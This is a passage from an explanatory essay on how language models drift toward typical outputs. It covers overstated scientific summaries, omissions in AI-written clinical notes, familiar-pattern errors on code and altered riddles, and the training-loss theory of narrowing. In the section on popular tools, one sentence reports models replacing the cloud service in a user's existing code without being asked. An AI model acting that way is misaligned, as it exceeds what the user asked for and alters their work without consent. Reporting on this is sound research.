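*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation.

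In one example, the original reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, but left out the weekly doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 80 had only narrow conclusions and 20 had at least one broad one. The models could therefore make errors in both directions:

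| Model | Narrow abstracts broadened (of 80) | Broad abstracts narrowed (of 20) | Narrow abstracts broadened when asked for accuracy (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 |

ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the narrow abstracts and narrowed 15% of the broad ones, a clear pull toward broadening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%, so it had almost no such pull.

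Most of the models drew broad conclusions more often when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the models tested, this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them more likely to think of one, but they didn't test this.

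They also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The experts were writing for other experts, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with press releases, whose writers have more reason to exaggerate.

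Some of the changes counted as broadening are minor, such as turning "was associated" into "is associated". The study didn't assess whether the broader claims were true.

### Do newer models still overstate findings?

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer systems that search for sources and write a report with citations. An AI judge compared each main claim with the full text of the cited sources and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5. The researchers treat claims that score 3 or more as materially overstated. Depending on the set of questions, 23% to 32% of claims by two versions of GPT-5.6 scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

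The systems often hadn't read what they cited. Luna, a version of GPT-5.6, opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving these two models the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both:

| Share of claims scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
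|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The instructions didn't backfire as the earlier accuracy prompt had, and they worked best when the model had the qualifications in front of it.

The scoring only checks for claims that are too strong, so it can't show whether models also make some claims too weak. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted changes in both directions when models rewrote sentences. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for the scan findings, and a model's paraphrase made it the definite cause.

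Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but this depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 16% of them and lowered the certainty of 3%. When it rewrote scientific findings as news, it raised the certainty of 15% and lowered the certainty of 31%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty more often than it lowered it in both tasks.

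When an instruction to preserve certainty was added to two more general ones, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. The rewriting still changed the certainty of about 40% of the scientific findings, down from 51% for paraphrases and 64% for news. As with posterior sampling for faces, errors can be split evenly between two directions and still be common.

Studies conflict on whether reducing randomness helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most likely next word. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at that setting, mostly increases. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so lowering the temperature isn't a dependable remedy.

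### When the reader wants the common view

Readers often want a summary to give only the common view. Someone choosing a kettle from 2,000 reviews mostly wants to know whether it works, not to read every odd complaint. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch replies to Peters and Chin-Yee that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science easier to understand. But in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says a generalization can seem helpful until one realizes it has changed the meaning.

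If the manager asks only whether nurses like the gloves, "17 of 20 favor them" is a good answer. "Nurses favor them" is hardly shorter and hides the disagreement. It is harder to justify leaving out the allergy, because a manager who doesn't know about it can't ask about it.

### What clinical notes leave out or make routine

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. An AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of models rejected those it found reasonably defensible. By this measure, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. On a sample of the notes, the error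 rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the reviewing rules and models.

The largest group of errors, 111 of the panel's 618 findings, involved allergies and medication. In one case the patient had answered the question about allergies, but the note listed a new prescription and no allergy status.

Some errors made an unusual consultation look routine. Notes from telephone calls described physical examinations (42 findings). Other notes recorded no swelling or redness in patients who had it (16), or treated an urgent warning sign as a reason for routine follow-up (10). These three kinds of error make up 11% of the findings, though the panel sometimes counted the same error more than once.

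Other errors made the case less typical. One note used the name of a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose name was inaudible, and another falsely recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain. Fox and colleagues didn't sort the errors by whether they made a case more or less typical, so the overall direction is unknown.

Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the note points to them. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested models on scoring pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models achieved 0.79 to 0.94 at identifying the worse note when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

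Structured extraction, in which a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, helped detect omissions. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

A checker also needs to know which missing facts matter. Two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, and they agreed only slightly more than chance (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, agreement was 0.66, but the models and some of the details were different.

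Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that listed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Of these 250 candidates, at least one of two clinicians considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. Even so, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both considered meaningful.

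## What happens to code and puzzles that break a familiar pattern?

Language models often treat an unusual program or riddle as the familiar one it resembles. In recent tests, the best reasoning model almost never made this mistake on short programs, but models still made it often on long programs and altered riddles. Unlike a face or a survey answer, code can be run, and a failed run gives the model evidence against its first attempt.

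### Two functions that trade names

In the programming language Python, `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays it. Python also lets programmers give these names to other functions, as in an example from *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023):

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

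If the first line of a Python program swaps the names `print` and `len`, `print` returns a length and `len` displays output. A function that should display the length of `x` must then use `len(print(x))`. A model that follows the familiar pattern writes `print(len(x))`, which would be correct in nearly every other Python program.

Suppose `x` is the word "cat". The correct version calculates the word's length and displays 3. The habitual version displays "cat" first, then tries to calculate the length of the result. Displaying a word produces no value to measure, so the program stops with an error.

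Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public Python code and, before each one, added a line swapping two of the built-in functions it used. The swap made the original code wrong, but models always gave it a higher probability than a version corrected for the swap. In two families of text models, OPT and GPT-3, the difference was greater for larger models. When four chat models had to pick the correct version, Anthropic's two were right 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's two less than 4% of the time.

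The wrong version was always the function's original code, which some of the models may have seen in training. That could have made their preference for it stronger than it would be with new code.

### When plus means minus

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran a similar test on 11 newer models. Each model received a program in a small C-like language and the language's formal rules, and had to work out the variables' final values. In one version, the rules swapped familiar operators, so + subtracted and − added. In another, letters from a rarely used ancient script replaced the operators. Both versions required the model to follow new rules, but only the swap conflicted with the symbols' usual meanings.

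The table gives the share of 162 short programs that some of the models got right.

| | Usual operators | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | 88% | 58% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

All of these models except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped operators than with unfamiliar ones, so the usual meanings of the symbols must have caused many of the errors. The format of the rules also mattered. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote them in smaller steps, QwQ's accuracy on swapped operators fell from 71% to 7%, while Gemini's hardly changed (97% to 98%).

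Longer reasoning didn't always help with unfamiliar rules. Asking GPT-4o mini to work step by step raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% with the usual operators, but lowered it from 6% to 2% with swapped ones.

Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled with long programs. On 165 machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, it was right 69% of the time with the usual operators, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with the usual operators swapped. Some of these errors must be ordinary mistakes made over many steps, but the gap between 49% and 26% suggests that the operators' familiar meanings still interfered.

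Variable names can mislead models too. Renaming a variable everywhere in a program doesn't change what the program does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that informative names helped models but made their results less consistent when the names changed.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

When a task has exactly one right answer, it shouldn't matter how common that answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does, using ciphers, reversed sentences and other simple tasks. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a less probable set, then shuffled the words of that set to make a third, very improbable set.

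GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a news sentence and 13% of the time when it was a shuffled one. Its accuracy at putting a reversed list of words back in order was 97% for news sentences and 53% for shuffled ones.

These differences in accuracy don't show whether the errors moved toward more common text. The published examples are mixed. GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as the real name "Annabeth", but in the same sentence it turned "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users", which is probably no more common. In another task, it counted 29 letters as 30, a much more common number in text.

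McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with the same arithmetic as in the example of the blurry cats and dogs. If a model decodes the cipher perfectly, only "Annathon" fits, and its rarity doesn't matter. But if the decoding is slightly uncertain, "Annathon" might fit only ten times as well as "Annabeth". If "Annabeth" is 1,000 times as common, it is then 100 times as likely as "Annathon" to be the model's answer. A strong prior can therefore affect even a task with one correct answer, because the model processes the evidence imperfectly.

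GPT-4 was also bad at decoding uncommon versions of the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones online, and below 3% for every other shift. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model almost solved several of the uncommon tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also generated more text before answering when the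 answer was improbable, so some of its accuracy on unusual cases came from longer reasoning.

### Copying text that looks wrong

Larger language models can be worse at copying text that contains mistakes, even though the answer is already in the prompt. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, produced several examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes one in which models had to repeat 7,344 sentences exactly, including any mistakes. One sentence included the phrase "will follow prios over directions", and the model had to choose between "prios" and "priors" for its copy. Small models usually kept the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. In two model families, performance declined even faster with size in versions trained to follow instructions or please human raters.

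Another task asked models to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ended in "heavy". GPT-4 did worse than chance and every GPT-3 model on the task's 936 examples because it tended to choose familiar endings, such as "fonder" here.

Larger models don't always do worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, accuracy fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest ones. With one worked example in the prompt, no task showed a steady decline.

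Newer models still make copying errors, but many are unrelated to what is typical. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code. Sometimes a model replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, which could be a pull toward the typical. Other times it copied correctly but continued past the end of the passage. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models in this study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced only 56% of the contract passages exactly. Both kinds of error count as failures in that figure.

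Very regular text can be harder to copy than irregular text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy long strings made of two symbols, and that accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. The models seem to find their place by looking for a similar stretch of text, so they lose it when stretches repeat. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) likewise found that leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repeated characters.

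These models can copy a random string correctly even though it is about as improbable as text can be, so improbability alone doesn't prevent correct copying. Unlike a random string, "prios" has a familiar version, "priors", that can replace it.

### Riddles without the trick

In a familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

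Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave some of the riddles to 100 adults.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick that wasn't there. That figure also includes newly invented tricks, so the share that repeated the original riddle's answer may be lower.

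Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. When a model could recite a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

The altered text makes clear that the question no longer needs a trick answer, and most people noticed. Questions shaped like riddles usually are riddles, and "How is this possible?" suggests a trick, which could justify a strong prior but not ignoring the changed text. Some altered riddles allow more than one sensible answer, so the researchers accepted any logically valid one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), another study of altered puzzles, turned open-ended riddles into closed questions to leave only one reading.

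All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so these results probably understate what such models can do. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all the riddles correctly, counting both original and altered versions. The study doesn't show whether models make the same mistake outside riddles, but it would matter more in medicine. In a familiar ethics case, parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs. If the case is changed so that the parents have agreed, advice on overriding their refusal would not apply.

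### Popular tools and outdated ones

Programmers rarely swap `len` and `print`, but they often need a language or library (a collection of ready-made code) other than the usual one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Python is a reasonable default for a small script, so Twist and colleagues asked models for the first code of five projects that need speed or close control of the machine, such as a trading platform with very short delays. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for such work. The researchers also asked each model to rank the best languages for each project, and its top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.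 The models could therefore often recommend a better language than the one they used, though a user who wants a quick prototype might still prefer Python.

The models also wrote code for 525 smaller Python tasks that didn't name a library. They used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. An extra library isn't necessarily a mistake. The prompt told the models to use an outside library, but changing that instruction gave similar results. Pandas, which handles tables of data, appeared in 58% of tasks, while Polars, a newer and fast-growing competitor, never appeared.

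All eight models are now old. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents, which work inside existing projects, use more varied libraries and add new ones more carefully. But *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models replaced the cloud service in a user's existing code without being asked.

Libraries also change after a model's training ends. For example, SciPy removed its `histogram` function and told programmers to use NumPy's instead. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes and asked 11 mostly small or older models to write code that used the new versions. When given a short description of the change, the models adopted it at least partly in 74.6% of programs, and 42.6% of those programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%.

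Only some of the failures came from using the old version. Among the programs that didn't adopt the change, 16.4% used the old version and 42.1% left out the required function. Others called functions that don't exist. Many of the programs that did adopt the change failed because the model supplied the wrong parameters.

### What a failed run adds

With code, a model can check its answer against the computer:

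1. The model writes `print(len(x))`.
2. The computer runs it and reports that it can't measure the length of nothing.
3. The model reads the message, looks for the cause and finds the swap.
4. It writes `len(print(x))` and runs the program again.

An error message is evidence that rules out the habitual answer, however likely the model's prior made it. A model restoring a blurry face gets no such evidence, because the true face isn't available for comparison.

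A model can also write a program for a task it would do badly by itself. McCoy and colleagues suggest running Python code as a possible remedy for the effects they found. For example, a program that moves every letter back 12 places works equally well on news and on nonsense.

Extra attempts help less when they add no information. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a test of 116 Python problems that each required a particular version of a library. Even with ten attempts per problem, GPT-4o solved only 39.9%. Models can improve their code somewhat by reviewing it, even without running it. When Ashik and colleagues had models reason before writing code or review it afterward, the share of programs that ran rose by about 11%, and the review contributed more.

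Some errors don't stop a program. If + means subtraction and a model uses it to add, the program runs normally but gives the wrong number. Catching that error requires a test case with a known correct result.

### Tests that cover only the usual cases

A test can reveal only errors in the cases it includes. In an invented example, an online shop records how many of each product it has in stock, and uses −1 for downloads, which never run out. A model that misses this convention writes the usual check:

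```python
def can_sell(stock, quantity):
    return stock >= quantity
```

| Stock | Customer wants | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 8 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | No | No |
| −1 | 1 | No | Yes |

If the tests contain only the top three rows, the program passes all of them, but the shop can't sell any downloads. More attempts won't help, because the model has no failed test to learn from.

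*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the original tests in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems for comparing models, missed many subtle bugs. A model can write more tests, but if it overlooked the meaning of −1 in the code, it may well leave it out of the tests too. Longer reasoning can uncover the problem if the convention appears somewhere in the project's files. If only the programmers know the convention, one of them has to write it down or add the missing test.

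## Does training on likelihood cause the pull?

Likelihood training doesn't by itself favor typical cases. A model that minimized its training loss exactly would reproduce the whole distribution, including the rare parts. In practice, errors about a small group raise the loss so little that training can leave large errors uncorrected, but only some of those errors make the group look more typical. The settings people use to choose outputs have a clearer effect, because most of them make common outputs even more common.

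### What the training loss measures

Most language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. The loss for each token is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm version of a bit.) The average loss is the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*)

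Here *p*(*y*) is how often outcome *y* really occurs, *q*(*y*) is the model's probability for it, and Σ sums over all possible outcomes.

Suppose again that 80% of animals are dogs and 20% are cats, and that a model has no evidence about the next one.

| Model's probability of a dog | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 94% | 0.612 |
| 99% | 0.929 |
| 100% | infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model gives dogs their true probability, 80%. The loss rises if the model exaggerates the majority, and it becomes infinite if the model gives cats zero probability and one appears.

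Even the perfect model has a loss of 0.500, because nobody can predict the next animal with certainty. The amount above this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

It is zero only if the model's probabilities are right for every outcome, however rare.

Predicting the average outcome for cases with the same evidence minimizes squared error, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains. If half the people with a certain background answer 2 and the other half answer 8, squared-error training leads a model to predict 5, which none of them chose. Cross-entropy training instead leads it to assign a 50% probability to each of the two answers.

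The loss alone doesn't determine what the outputs look like, though. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, typically learn with a squared error. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) added heavy noise to photographs of faces and had such a model remove it in a single step. With typical faces, the result kept features such as the pose. With unusual faces, common features replaced the distinctive ones, as averaging would predict. But normal generation takes many small steps, often adding fresh noise, and in principle this draws from the whole distribution.

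### Two ways to measure the distance

Swapping *p* and *q* changes the KL divergence. The version above, which likelihood training minimizes, weights each mistake by how often the outcome occurs. The reverse version, KL(*q*‖*p*), weights it by how often the model produces the outcome. For a model that always outputs "dog", the likelihood version is infinite, but the reverse version is 0.22 nats, the same as for a model that gives dogs and cats 50% each.

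Both versions are zero when the model matches the data perfectly, so the choice between them matters when it can't. Suppose the real data form two separate clusters and the model can only produce a single bell curve. Minimizing the likelihood version gives a wide curve that covers both clusters and the empty space between them. If the clusters are far enough apart, minimizing the reverse version gives a narrow curve over one of them. A model that is too simple for its data is therefore more likely to drop a group when trained with the reverse version, which is common in preference training, than when trained on likelihood.

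### Why a small group barely affects the loss

Suppose a group makes up 1 in 1,000 cases and a model gives it a tenth of its true share, 1 in 10,000. The model gives the missing probability to everyone else, so their share rises from 0.999 to 0.9999. The extra loss is the KL divergence:

- for the group, 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.0001) = 0.0023
- for everyone else, 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.9999) = −0.0009
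- in total, about 0.0014 nats

The group has almost disappeared from the model's output, but making all the other training examples 0.14% more probable would offset the extra loss. Even if the model gave the group only a thousandth of its true share, the extra loss would be about 0.006 nats.

Giving the group ten times its true share adds about 0.0067 nats to the loss, nearly five times as much as giving it a tenth of its share, because it takes more probability away from everyone else. So when a model gets a rare group's share wrong by a given factor, the loss rises less if the share is too small than if it is too large.

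Training changes a model in proportion to how much each change would reduce the loss, so common cases have most of the influence. Engelke and colleagues likewise say that generative model training typically focuses on the bulk of the distribution rather than its extremes.

### Few examples, and the need to memorize them

Rare groups also have few training examples, which makes a model's errors about them larger but doesn't bias those errors in one direction. In a random sample of 1,000 training cases, a 1-in-1,000 group has a 37% chance of not appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and a 26% chance of appearing more than once. A model that copied the shares in its sample would therefore sometimes underrepresent the group and sometimes overrepresent it, but would be right on average.

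A single unusual example is also hard to interpret, since it might be a fluke or the only sample of a real group. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) shows that a learning program can't distinguish the two cases, so it must learn both in order to do well. Feldman (2019) made the underlying argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He counts an example as memorized if a model gets it right after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

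If 100 rare types of bird each make up 1 in 1,000 photographs, together they make up 10%, so a model that ignores types it has seen only once can lose a lot of accuracy. A model without the capacity to learn so many exceptions may label these birds as the common species they resemble, which would be a pull toward the typical. Feldman's theory covers classification, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments with images and language supported it.

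*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) uses "memorize" in another sense. The researchers trained image generators on handwritten digits in which every 1 was green and all other digits were red, to test whether the models would learn that color and shape are separate and produce, say, a green 7. The models mostly didn't. One type made 87% of its 1s green but only about 1% of its other digits. After training on balanced colors, it made 35% of its 1s green.

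This behavior matches the training data, which had no green 7s, so a model with the lowest possible loss would behave the same way. It still matters for unusual combinations of features. For example, if the training data include Brugada syndrome, a rare heart disorder, only in adults, a model may never generate a heart recording of a child who has it.

### Where does the missing probability go?

If a model gives rare cases too little probability, it must give something else too much. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) looked for this excess in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained one model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language where they could calculate every sentence's probability. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this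 language and tested them on 500,000 new sentences from it.

The models gave the new sentences too little probability, especially the rare ones. Some shortfall is inevitable because the average shortfall in log probability on real sentences is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The larger shortfall for rare sentences is more informative. With 30 million training sentences, it shrank and then leveled off.

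However, LeBrun and colleagues found that the models gave too much probability to nonsense made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. The missing probability didn't go to common sentences, so the models were less accurate on rare sentences without pulling them toward common ones. The largest models tested were GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, so the size of the error may not carry over to newer ones.

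Image models show more signs of a pull. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,000 real images with images that four models generated from the same captions, automatically measuring 32,000 visual concepts in both sets. All four models suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them, and errors tended to be larger for rare concepts. Bird feeders and DVDs were underrepresented, while palm trees were overrepresented. But image generators usually apply guidance, a setting that also reduces variety, so the comparison can't show how much of this comes from training.

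### Is narrowing inevitable?

Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that training on likelihood does cause the pull toward the average. In their view, people differ in endless ways but a model has a finite number of parameters, so it has to treat similar cases alike and loses some of what makes each one different. They add that developers aim for average accuracy and use output settings that favor likely tokens.

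In one of two experiments by Xie and Xie, ChatGPT predicted the 2004 incomes of 6,041 participants in a long-running US survey. When the researchers gave it only each person's age, race and gender, its predictions varied much less than real incomes, because people with the same background got nearly the same number. The predictions varied more when the researchers added each person's occupation, and then their incomes from five earlier years.

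In the other experiment, ChatGPT rewrote 2,000 scientific abstracts from the subject, the title, a summary or the full text. The less information it had, the more alike the new abstracts were. They were nearly as varied as the originals only when ChatGPT had the full abstract to polish.

The income result is what one would expect from good predictions, because best guesses vary less than reality. In an invented example, the variance of real incomes is 100:

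| What the model knows | Variance of its best guesses | Variance left unexplained | Variance of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Background and occupation | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Those and past incomes | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Only the best guesses become more varied as the information improves. Xie and Xie asked for predictions, so a narrow spread doesn't show that the model had lost the rest of the distribution. The abstracts are better evidence of narrowing because writing a text is closer to drawing a sample, but ChatGPT's output also reflects preference training and output settings.

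A finite number of parameters doesn't limit how varied a model's outputs can be either. A bell curve has only two parameters, and its spread can be arbitrarily wide. Limited capacity makes it harder to predict each person's income, but a model that can't distinguish between people can still assign each of them a realistic range of incomes.

### Measuring repetition

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) respond to the claim that the pull is inevitable. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical. If the real distribution is 80% dogs and 20% cats, its collision probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the real distribution, so a ratio above 1 means too much repetition and a ratio below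 1 means too much variety. A model that produces 70% dogs and 30% cats has a collision probability of 0.58 and a ratio of 0.85.

Training on a different sample gives a slightly different model, so Skobelev and colleagues consider the average over many training runs:

average ratio = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / real collision probability

The variance term measures how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run. Suppose half the runs give dogs 90% and half give them 70%. The average of 80% is correct, but the collision probabilities are 0.82 and 0.58, which average 0.70 instead of the 0.68 that a steady 80% would give. So unbiased errors still make outputs more repetitive on average.

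Bias is the difference between the average model and the truth, and its square also adds repetition. The alignment term is positive if the model tends to exaggerate common outcomes and negative if it tends to understate them. If every run gives dogs 70%, the squared bias adds 0.02 and alignment subtracts 0.12, so the collision probability falls from 0.68 to 0.58. Errors from limited data can therefore cause too much repetition or too little.

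Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

|model's collision probability − real collision probability| ≤ √KL(*p*‖*q*)

The proof uses pairs of independent outputs. The probability that a pair matches differs between the model and reality by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this distance is at most √(KL/2). The KL divergence for two independent outputs is twice that for one, so the limit for pairs is √KL. As likelihood training approaches its minimum, the model's error in how often outputs match must therefore approach zero.

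### Errors in both directions

To test the theory, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models from scratch on an artificial language. The models' output was too varied with the least training data but too repetitive over most of the range of data sizes. In that part of the range, limited data favored repetition, though not always.

They also fine-tuned four language models on answers to three large opinion surveys. The models predicted how different demographic groups would answer. The table gives the range of median collision ratios across the surveys.

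| | Before fine-tuning | Highest during fine-tuning | With the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 1.92–1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 2.19–2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.18–1.97 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99–1.10 | 1.34–2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

Three models began with too much repetition. Qwen3.5-2B began with about the right amount, got worse after a little fine-tuning, and recovered with more data. After about 3,000 training answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

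For programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar two solutions were instead of requiring an exact match. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

These results are good evidence that narrowing isn't inevitable when there is enough data from the target population. All four models are small. Developers had also already trained them to follow instructions, so the initial ratios don't isolate the effect of likelihood training.

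### What the collision ratio can miss

A model can have a ratio near 1 and still underrepresent a small group. If it gives the 1-in-1,000 group a tenth of its share, the chance that two outputs come from the same group rises from 0.9980 to 0.9998, a ratio of 1.002. Removing the group altogether would give almost the same ratio. The KL limit is also too loose to help much here, because it would allow a difference of √0.0014, or 0.037, about 20 times the actual one. The main survey test also covered only combinations of question and demographic group with at least 60 real answers.

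The ratio also doesn't show whether the right outputs are the common ones. A model that produced 80% cats and 20% dogs would have a ratio of exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that their medians don't establish a match, so they also compared the distributions directly. Typically, 32% to 76% of a model's probability had to move to other answers to match the real distribution before fine-tuning, and 6% to 11% afterward. A model could match a group's distribution perfectly and still assign answers to the wrong people, which was also a weakness of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 described earlier.

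The limit also becomes too loose to be useful for long texts, because the KL divergence adds up over the tokens. If the excess loss averages 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 1 nat after 100 tokens, and the limit then allows any collision probability.

### How temperature and truncation change the odds

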